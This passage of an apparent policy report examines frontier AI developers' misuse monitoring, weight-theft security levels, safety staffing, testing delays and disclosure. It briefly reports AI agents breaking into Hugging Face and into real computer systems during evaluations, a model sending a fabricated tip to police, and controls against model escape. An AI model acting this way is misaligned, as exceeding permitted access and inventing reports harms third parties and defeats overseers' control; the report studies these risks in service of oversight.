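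Encryption can also prevent human review. If a customer's requests are readable only inside a sealed part of the server, an automated classifier can run there and block some of them, but no reviewer can look at what it blocked. A developer that accepts this arrangement has to rely on the classifier alone.

### Models that reach users through other companies

Suppose a tutoring company builds an app on a developer's model, and a million students each send it ten requests a day. The developer sees one business customer sending ten million requests a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, that customer gets 5,000 false flags a day, so the three-flag rule is useless. If one student is planning a crime, the developer can't single him out unless the app labels each request with a code for the student who sent it. The developer can close the company's account, but that would cut off all one million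 students.

A developer that sells its model through a cloud provider may see even less. The provider may hold the conversations, the payment records and the customer's identity, and the developer gets only what the contract allows. The provider may not know which patterns of use the developer considers dangerous. Rao and colleagues, quoting earlier research, write that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information".

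If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the developer may see nothing of how it is used. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but the flags go to the customer. One workshop participant asked Rao's team how anyone could monitor a model on a network with no outside connection, which is how some governments run their most sensitive systems. If such a customer is careful and honest, its own security staff may monitor the model better than the developer could, but a dishonest customer can ignore the flags. With open weights, the developer may have no customer relationship with the people running the model.

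Contracts could solve part of this problem. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the May workshop wanted contracts to specify who must notify whom after an incident, who must preserve evidence and who may audit it. They noted that resellers and cloud providers may control the technical records, and that an organisation that buys a model through them can find out less during an incident. These measures need no new science, but somebody has to pay for them. Participants in the earlier workshops told Rao's team that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers may not pay extra for monitoring.

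Official guidance on responding to misuse is still being planned. NIST intends to revise its main guide to computer security incidents. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover security incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction, with no deadline for either. This division may be hard to maintain. Sean McGregor argued in his slides for the workshop that it is already a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is supposed to refuse. On his view, a jailbreak would belong with the company's security team, which already has procedures for investigating and repairing a breach.

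### Why finding no misuse proves little

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is successfully misusing her company's model, and a month passes without a confirmed case. If monitoring catches such a person 95% of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 5%, but if it catches him 20% of the time, she should lower it only to 44%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore strong evidence against misuse only if monitoring works well, and the developer rarely knows how well it works.

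In the example with a billion exchanges, the 95% catch rate was an assumption. A real developer would know that it had confirmed 95 attempts, but not whether there had been 100 or 1,000. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that reliable labels for what happens after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. Skilled attackers are also the most likely to be missed. If the same classifier both blocks requests and raises flags, a jailbreak that gets past it will not be flagged either.

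Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. The cases show that monitoring catches some serious attackers, but nobody can calculate from them what share it catches.

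A developer can measure part of this share by testing its own monitoring. Its red-teamers could open ordinary accounts and carry out 100 realistic misuse projects without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 60, the developer can estimate that it would catch roughly 60% of attackers who behave like its red team.

A company can also estimate the total number of attackers by comparing two ways of finding them, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose classifiers find 50 attackers and investigators following other leads find 40, with 20 on both lists. The investigators found 40% of the attackers on the classifiers' list. If they found the same share of all attackers, there are about 100 in total, and the company has found 70. Anthropic identified the 832 accounts through both automated safeguards and investigations, so it may already have the data for such an estimate.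 The result would probably be too low, because attackers careful enough to avoid one method are likely to avoid the other.

A developer can fail to notice even its own activity. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. According to Anthropic, this went undetected for 72 days. The delay occurred even though no customer was trying to hide anything and no privacy agreement prevented detection.

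## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it like an open-weight model, running it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans and training it to stop refusing requests. Of the common safeguards, only filtering the training data would still help.

Running stolen weights also costs far less than training a new model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, for under $5. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently (Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024). There may have been others, since companies have little reason to announce a theft. A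 developer may not notice a theft either, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to assess who might want to steal the weights, how skilled those people are and whether an employee might help them. Security should then match the risk "to the extent possible". If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, the developer should develop it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has grown. This work has to start early, because partly trained weights can be worth stealing before anyone has finished testing what the model can do.

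### Five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. They defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. The measures below are typical examples for each level, and each level builds on the ones before it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
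| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical log-in keys, encrypted storage, tests by hired hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Few copies of the weights, approval by two people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Strict limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even during use |
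| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks with no outside connection, shielded buildings, specially secured chips |

An attacker at SL5, the highest security level, is far more capable than one at the lowest. It is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the measures needed to stop such an attacker. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre operators.

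### Fewer people, and a second signature

The simplest way to make theft harder is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 0.1% chance each year of recruiting, blackmailing or planting any given employee. If 500 people can copy the weights, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will be working for the service within a year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If only 20 can, the chance is 2%.

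Most staff can do their jobs without copying the weights. RAND points out that most uses don't require flexible access to all of them, so a developer can provide software that runs an experiment and returns only the result. Engineers have to build that software, and researchers have to wait when it doesn't support what they want to try. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that researchers at some companies still sometimes had weights on their laptops.

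Two-person approval adds a check on the people who still have access. In Anthropic's version, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. If 20 people have access, the chance that the intelligence service controls two of them is about 0.02%. That estimate is too low, because a service that has recruited one employee may try harder to recruit another. A lone insider can also invent a good reason, which a busy colleague may approve without looking closely.

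The main burden is staff time. If staff make 200 requests a day and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each, the checks take 33 hours a day, or about four full-time jobs. A company can reduce this by approving each request in ten seconds, but then the colleague's approval adds very little protection.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weight files are large, which gives the defender an advantage. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. A thief who has broken in can copy them in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer caps outgoing data at one megabit per second, the same theft takes 185 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice it.

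A cap on outgoing data must leave room for answers to customers. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out two terabytes every six days. A cap that allows this much traffic would not stop a patient thief who can disguise the weights as ordinary traffic. A cap works much better for a model that only the company's own researchers use. If they need 10,000 tokens a second, sending out two terabytes at that rate would take about 19 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. They suggest reducing the outputs, for instance by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves. But a thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, at some loss of quality, needs only a quarter of the time.

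Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected to tighten them. It found that it had to learn where its data was going to introduce them, which helped it detect intrusions. That work takes engineers' time, and somebody has to approve every legitimate transfer of a large file as an exception.

Caps on data don't protect the know-how behind a model. An employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). But a thief who gets only the know-how still has to pay to train a model.

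### Isolated hardware

At SL5, the weights would sit in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Weight Enclave, a group of machines in a single building. The enclave is part of a larger network with no outside connection. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclave. The rooms have shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors and no wireless devices, and two vetted people must be present at all times. The chips decrypt data only internally, so an attacker who controls the host computer still can't read the weights.

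The only public cost estimate for SL5 is rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's security levels, puts full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. His figure doesn't separate the cost of the security from that of the data centre, which would be very expensive anyway.

Suitable chips are also hard to get. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer has to ask for them long before it knows whether its models will need them.

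Research would slow down as well. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclave. Without that rule, a researcher might change a line of code and rerun an experiment within a minute. If testing and signing each change took two hours, she could try four changes in a working day. Experiments that don't use the weights could run under looser rules elsewhere on the isolated network. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks.

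For a company that depends on sales, the biggest drawback of an isolated network is probably that it can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer whose best model creates value by automating research inside the company. If the developer also sells access to that model online, it has to keep another copy outside the isolated network, and a thief will target that copy.

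### What Anthropic's standard left out

In May 2025, Anthropic announced it had put more than 100 security controls in place as part of ASL-3. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% minimum it had expected to need. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 employees would have 52 people in these jobs, which would cost about $21 million a year at $400,000 per person.

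The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what the excluded attackers could already do. That reasoning is plausible for a state with its own weapons programme, but such a state could pass the weights on or lose them to somebody else.

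Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic". Until Anthropic amended a footnote on 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Two-person approval still applies to the excluded employees, so they can't take the weights freely. But Anthropic's claim to have met the standard is little evidence that the weights are protected from the employees best placed to steal them.

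Anthropic's ASL-3 standard resembles RAND's SL3 in its protection against outside criminals but offers less protection against insiders. Anthropic now thinks some protections, including defence against the most capable states, may be beyond a single company.

Other companies had promised less. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 in version 2.0 of its framework for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's 2025 framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

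### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's pause is the best public example of a developer accepting delay for security. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. On 7 August it also paused Astra, and work on the model then had to meet controls that included stronger protection and encryption of the weights. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

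Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. As a rough guide, a cluster that costs $5 billion a year to own and run wastes about $190 million if idle for two weeks. OpenAI's loss may have been proportionally smaller, because it could use idle machines for other work. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones in September.

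Most of the new controls are meant to stop a model from escaping, whereas RAND's levels concern protection against thieves. The two overlap, since cutting a machine off from the internet makes both escape and theft harder, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider. But OpenAI hasn't specified which attackers its improved weight protection would stop, so outsiders can't place it on RAND's scale. They also can't tell how much of the delay was due to preventing theft.

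### What audits and penetration tests can detect

Anthropic holds several security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For certificates like these, outside auditors check that a company has sensible controls and follows them. An auditor might pick 50 occasions on which someone used the weights and confirm that a second person had approved each one. This catches carelessness, but it won't reveal a software flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about.

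Existing standards also fit AI data centres poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation found that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI computing, and that companies may hesitate to shut down a compromised system because lost computing time is expensive. NIST has drafted a guideline specifically for AI data centres.

Penetration testing can show that model weights are vulnerable to theft, but a failed attempt is decent evidence of security only against attackers like the testers. Five testers working for four weeks put in about 0.4 person-years, while 1,000 attackers working for two years put in 2,000 person-years, about 5,000 times as much. The testers also can't blackmail an engineer or tamper with a shipment of chips, and they rarely have a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Nevo therefore wants the National Security Agency, the US military's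 Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using the methods a hostile state would use.

### Should governments supply part of the protection?

Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves. A developer suffers only part of the harm when a foreign state steals its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily while its competitors don't. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), each further layer of protection also costs much more than the last, while benefits such as national security go largely to the public.

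Some of the protection can only come from a government, which can check an applicant against intelligence files, warn a company about a planned operation and provide encryption equipment that ordinary businesses can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues are less certain than Nevo that all this is necessary, and list as an open question whether a company could vet its own staff well enough.

The objection is that taxpayers would pay to guard the property of some of the world's richest companies, and that the government would gain some control in return. Nevo proposes that the government own the SL5 data centres, which would give it a say in who could use the models inside them. The secrecy that kept out spies could also keep out independent testers, and security clearances might exclude many foreign researchers. Success still wouldn't be guaranteed, since SL5 is defined only as security that "could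 plausibly" stop the most capable states. A company could also use the wait for government help as an excuse for not doing what it can do alone, such as protecting itself against insiders.

The case for government help is strongest where only a government has the necessary powers or information, as with intelligence files and realistic test attacks. The case for government funding is much weaker, because a government could provide these services and charge developers for them.

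To address the worry about cost and delay, Nevo proposes preparing the tools for SL5 now without requiring anyone to use them yet. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. But within days of getting new test results, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical. A developer that needed SL5 after such a result would have to stop work for half a year or carry on with weights it couldn't protect from a determined state.

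## Finding the people, money and time

The company trying to sell a model also employs the people who test it, secure it and monitor it for misuse. These people need a plan with a budget and dates, a named person responsible for each part, specialists in biology and computer security, time to test before release, and someone with the authority to delay the release. A company can have all of this on paper and still fail in practice, though there is usually evidence when it does.

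| What the work needs | How it can fail | Where the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A plan with resources and dates | Managers set the dates before anyone has counted the staff | Goals that slip, or that the company rewrites just before they fall due |
| A named owner | Two teams each assume that the other is checking | An incident in an area that neither team covered |
| Specialists | Software engineers grade answers about virology | Test reports that don't state who did the grading |
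| Time to test | The company announces a launch date first | Safety documents that come out after the model or describe an earlier version |
| Authority to delay | The person in charge of safety works for the person who wants to launch | A company that has never moved a release because of a test |

These traces aren't proof, since a company that has never delayed a release may never have had a bad result. That explanation gets harder to believe with each more capable model.

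### Who owns the problem

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about training and release, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The policy doesn't specify who prevails if they disagree, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. Employees who think the company is breaking its own rules can report this anonymously, including to someone who doesn't work under the officer.

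Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals with target dates, and it states that many of them need people from different departments to work together. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that such work is hard to staff because it can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that grading itself in public will force it to find the people. The goals are not binding. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A company can meet such goals by starting projects or writing a report, so meeting them is weak evidence that its protections improved. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

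A developer may not notice that nobody is responsible for a task until something goes wrong. Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the company's models were later found to have broken into real computer systems during such evaluations. Anthropic had relied largely on how the test environment was set up and had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

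Review can also fall behind when the rest of the company speeds up. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

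Those faults affected the model's own behaviour rather than what customers did with it, but a misuse team can have the same problem. If engineers produce 100 items a week that need checking and reviewers can clear 80, 260 items are waiting after three months. A manager can see the backlog growing long before there is an incident. Anthropic has warned investors that its use of AI to speed up research may make its models improve faster than its safety work, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.

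### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

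Automation works well for tests that a program can run, but it helps less with the slow search for new weaknesses. Suppose a particular jailbreak takes an average of 600 hours of skilled work to find. Five testers working 40 hours a week have about a 28% chance of finding it in one week and an 86% chance in six weeks. A developer that allows only one week will probably miss the jailbreak and report a clean result.

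The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. Outsiders can't check whether this is true, and a little extra training can change how readily a model refuses.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would help with both problems. A developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the model's weights change. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The proposal concerns use inside the company, but a similar rule could apply to public releases. Small changes are the awkward part. If every minor repair to the weights restarted the clock, a developer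 would have a reason to put repairs off. annawang would let the auditor approve early use of one version in an emergency.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. It could also give misuse testers two weeks, but the largest laboratory uplift trial took eight weeks.

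Outsiders can spot late paperwork more easily than rushed testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework and released Grok 4 in July without publishing any test results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published the framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

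Google's explanation is weak, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI's is more reasonable if a stronger model with the same protections was already on sale, though OpenAI could have made that case in a short note. These delays don't prove that the companies skipped tests, but they meant that nobody outside the companies could object to the results before customers were using the models.

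### Anthropic's own lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had broken its policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomous work without updating the policy, even though the policy arguably required an update. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk.

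The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six and began systematically tracking missing techniques. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

The three-day delay hardly matters, but leaving out the techniques does, because it makes a model look weaker than it is, and a team in a hurry is likely to skip them. The longer interval is therefore defensible, but it also means that Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

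Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which spares staff from adding last-minute changes. Separately, when Anthropic releases a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model. Few companies publish lists of their own lapses, and a company that doesn't may not have looked for them.

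### What is known about the cost

No frontier developer appears to publish the total amount it spends on misuse testing or complying with rules, or the total number of people who do this work. The available figures are partial, and most come from Anthropic. In May 2024, the company said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas. A year later it reported 5.2%, though it may not have counted the same jobs. In July 2026 it was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse ranging from nuclear weapons to financial fraud, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

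The security effort of spring 2026 gives a better idea of the people and time required. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

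If an engineer costs $400,000 a year and the move lasted three months, the salaries come to $15 million. That figure overstates the cost of safety in one way, since customers would have wanted more reliable software anyway. But it leaves out the features that nobody built, and their absence may have cost the company far more.

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, it had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period. The engineers' estimated $15 million is about 0.09% of that half-year revenue.

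Delaying a model is much more expensive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). At its average rate for the first half of the year, the company takes in about $3.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay costs about $380 million, or 25 times the engineers' salaries. Anthropic would recover some of that money later from customers who wait, but not from those who switch to a competitor for good.

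Anthropic can't claim to lack money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale raised another $81 billion. People are harder to find than money. The senior engineers Anthropic moved in November had other work to do, and it can't quickly hire replacements who know its systems.

### Large and small developers

Critics of regulation often argue that fixed costs favour big companies, because a test costs the same whoever pays for it. The table compares Anthropic with a hypothetical company that earned $10 million in the same six months, using METR's cost figures for two sets of biology questions and the largest laboratory trial.

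| Item | Cost | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of the small company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | 0.002% | 4% |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | 0.02% | 29% |
| Laboratory uplift trial | $1.9 million | 0.01% | 19% |
| All three | $5.2 million | 0.03% | 52% |

Staffing is a similar burden. If a company of 20 people employs one biologist, one security specialist and one person to handle reports of misuse, those three make up 15% of its workforce.

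The arithmetic is right, but it exaggerates the problem. A small developer doesn't have to create its own question sets or repeat a trial that others have published. All three items together also come to only about 7% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so a developer that can raise enough money to train a frontier model can probably pay for the tests too.

Regulators can also lighten the duties on smaller developers. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work, and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A ten-person company could train a capable open model further on virology papers and publish the result, for much less than a laboratory trial costs.

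It makes more sense to tie the duties to what a model can do. A model that does badly on a cheap set of questions about a field needs little further testing in that field, whoever made it. This would spare most small companies the expensive trials, but not the few whose models do well. A public testing body could run the trials for those few and share the results, since a capable model is just as dangerous when its developer is short of money.

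### Does the spending pay for itself?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian policy group, argues in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that managing risk well is a good investment. IST says a careful company avoids lawsuits and damage to its reputation, is better placed to win government contracts, and finds it easier to hire talented people, keep its customers and attract investors.

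The only figure in the letter comes from the consultancy Bain, which found that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI projects. This may be because well-run companies are better at both responsible AI and making money from AI. "Responsible AI" also covers much more than misuse, including bias and privacy. IST doesn't estimate the cost of the work, so it can't show that the returns exceed it.

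Its argument is still plausible for some harms. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss to the company by more than one percentage point. A large fraud or hacking case could cause a loss like that, because victims sue and customers leave.

The argument is weakest for the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $50 million loses at most $50 million, whether its model causes $50 million of damage or $50 billion. Anthropic, which the stock market valued at around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, has far more to lose. So the small developers that find safeguards hardest to afford also have the least financial reason to buy them.

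### Why one company hesitates to wait

A company that delays a release pays for the delay, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose two companies compete and a delay by either one prevents $1 billion in expected harm. Each company would have borne 5% of that harm, or $50 million. A company that delays alone loses $400 million because customers switch to its competitor. If both delay, each loses only $80 million, because customers have no better product to switch to.

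A company that delays alone ends up $350 million worse off. If both delay, each is $20 million better off, because it also benefits from the other's delay. But each would do better still by letting the other wait and taking its customers. Without an agreement both can rely on, neither delays, and society bears $2 billion in expected harm that the companies could have prevented for $160 million.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios report in which unnamed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

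### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

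Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

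The company still promises to keep up its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its promises to delay now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over its competitors | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
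| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| It is level with a competitor that has weak protections | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from what the policy leaves out, may describe the usual situation. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also has to judge how far ahead it is and how safe its competitors are, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to do so.

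The policy has another gap that matters for misuse, because its first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without triggering either promise.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model with worse safeguards, because a pause would then protect few people. It is much weaker if competitors are watching one another, because each has less reason to stop if it knows Anthropic may carry on when others do. Anthropic's second promise could help, but only if the other companies can show convincingly that their models are safe.

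To solve this problem, Amodei now wants laws that block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such laws would resemble Anthropic's old pledge but bind every developer. In the two-company example, they would remove each company's temptation to leave the waiting to the other.

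### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

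There is a good case for such a clause. Once attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards, strict checks on OpenAI's model stop few of them and still hinder scientists. The requirement to announce the change also gives outsiders a chance to object.

But OpenAI could meet that condition with weak safeguards if a competitor's were weaker still. If the competitor's safeguards stop 10% of attackers, OpenAI's could go from stopping 95% to stopping 20%. Whether OpenAI could make that change would then depend on its own judgement about overall risk. It doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

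### A delay that no rule required

Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators in. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next model without waiting for its competitors. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic had said in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the delay shows that it may actually use that freedom.

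It was still a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei continues to regard stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Going ahead in November would not have broken any promise he had made. The company's seven founders control just over half of the votes on key matters through a special share, so outside shareholders would struggle to speed them up, and it is also hard for anyone else to slow them down.

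## Showing outsiders that the work was done

A company can test its models carefully and build good safeguards but still struggle to prove it to outsiders, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company. NIST therefore asks developers, in Objective 7 of its draft, to publish what they did. To decide whether to believe a developer's account, customers, regulators and researchers need either enough detail to judge for themselves or someone they trust who has seen the unpublished evidence.

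### What a useful report contains

| Part of the report | Too vague to check | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The company ran extensive evaluations | Which version it tested, with safeguards on or off, who did the testing and for how many hours |
| Results | The model gives little meaningful help | Success rates with and without the model, the number of people tested, and any danger the tests couldn't rule out |
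| Safeguards | The model has strong, layered protections | How long red-teamers took to defeat them, and how often they refuse legitimate requests |
| Grounds for release | The benefits outweigh the risks | The residual risk the company estimated, the level it would have refused to accept, and who decided |

Anthropic promises much of this in its regular risk reports. It has to describe the threats it considered, the evidence about each model, how well its protections work, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. It must also report important changes or lapses in its protections since the previous report. This last item may be the most useful to an outsider, because a company can quietly weaken a safeguard after describing it.

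### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for withholding parts of a report: the details would help attackers, reveal trade secrets or disclose classified information.

A working jailbreak would help attackers much more than knowing that testers needed 30 hours to find it, although attackers might use that figure to choose which company's model to attack first. A company can publish the hours and give the jailbreak itself only to a trusted reviewer, who can check that it no longer works. However, each reviewer who keeps a copy gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce the risk of theft by reading confidential material only on the AI company's machines.

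Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a fact that would help a rival may also be important for judging the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could show other developers how to speed up too.

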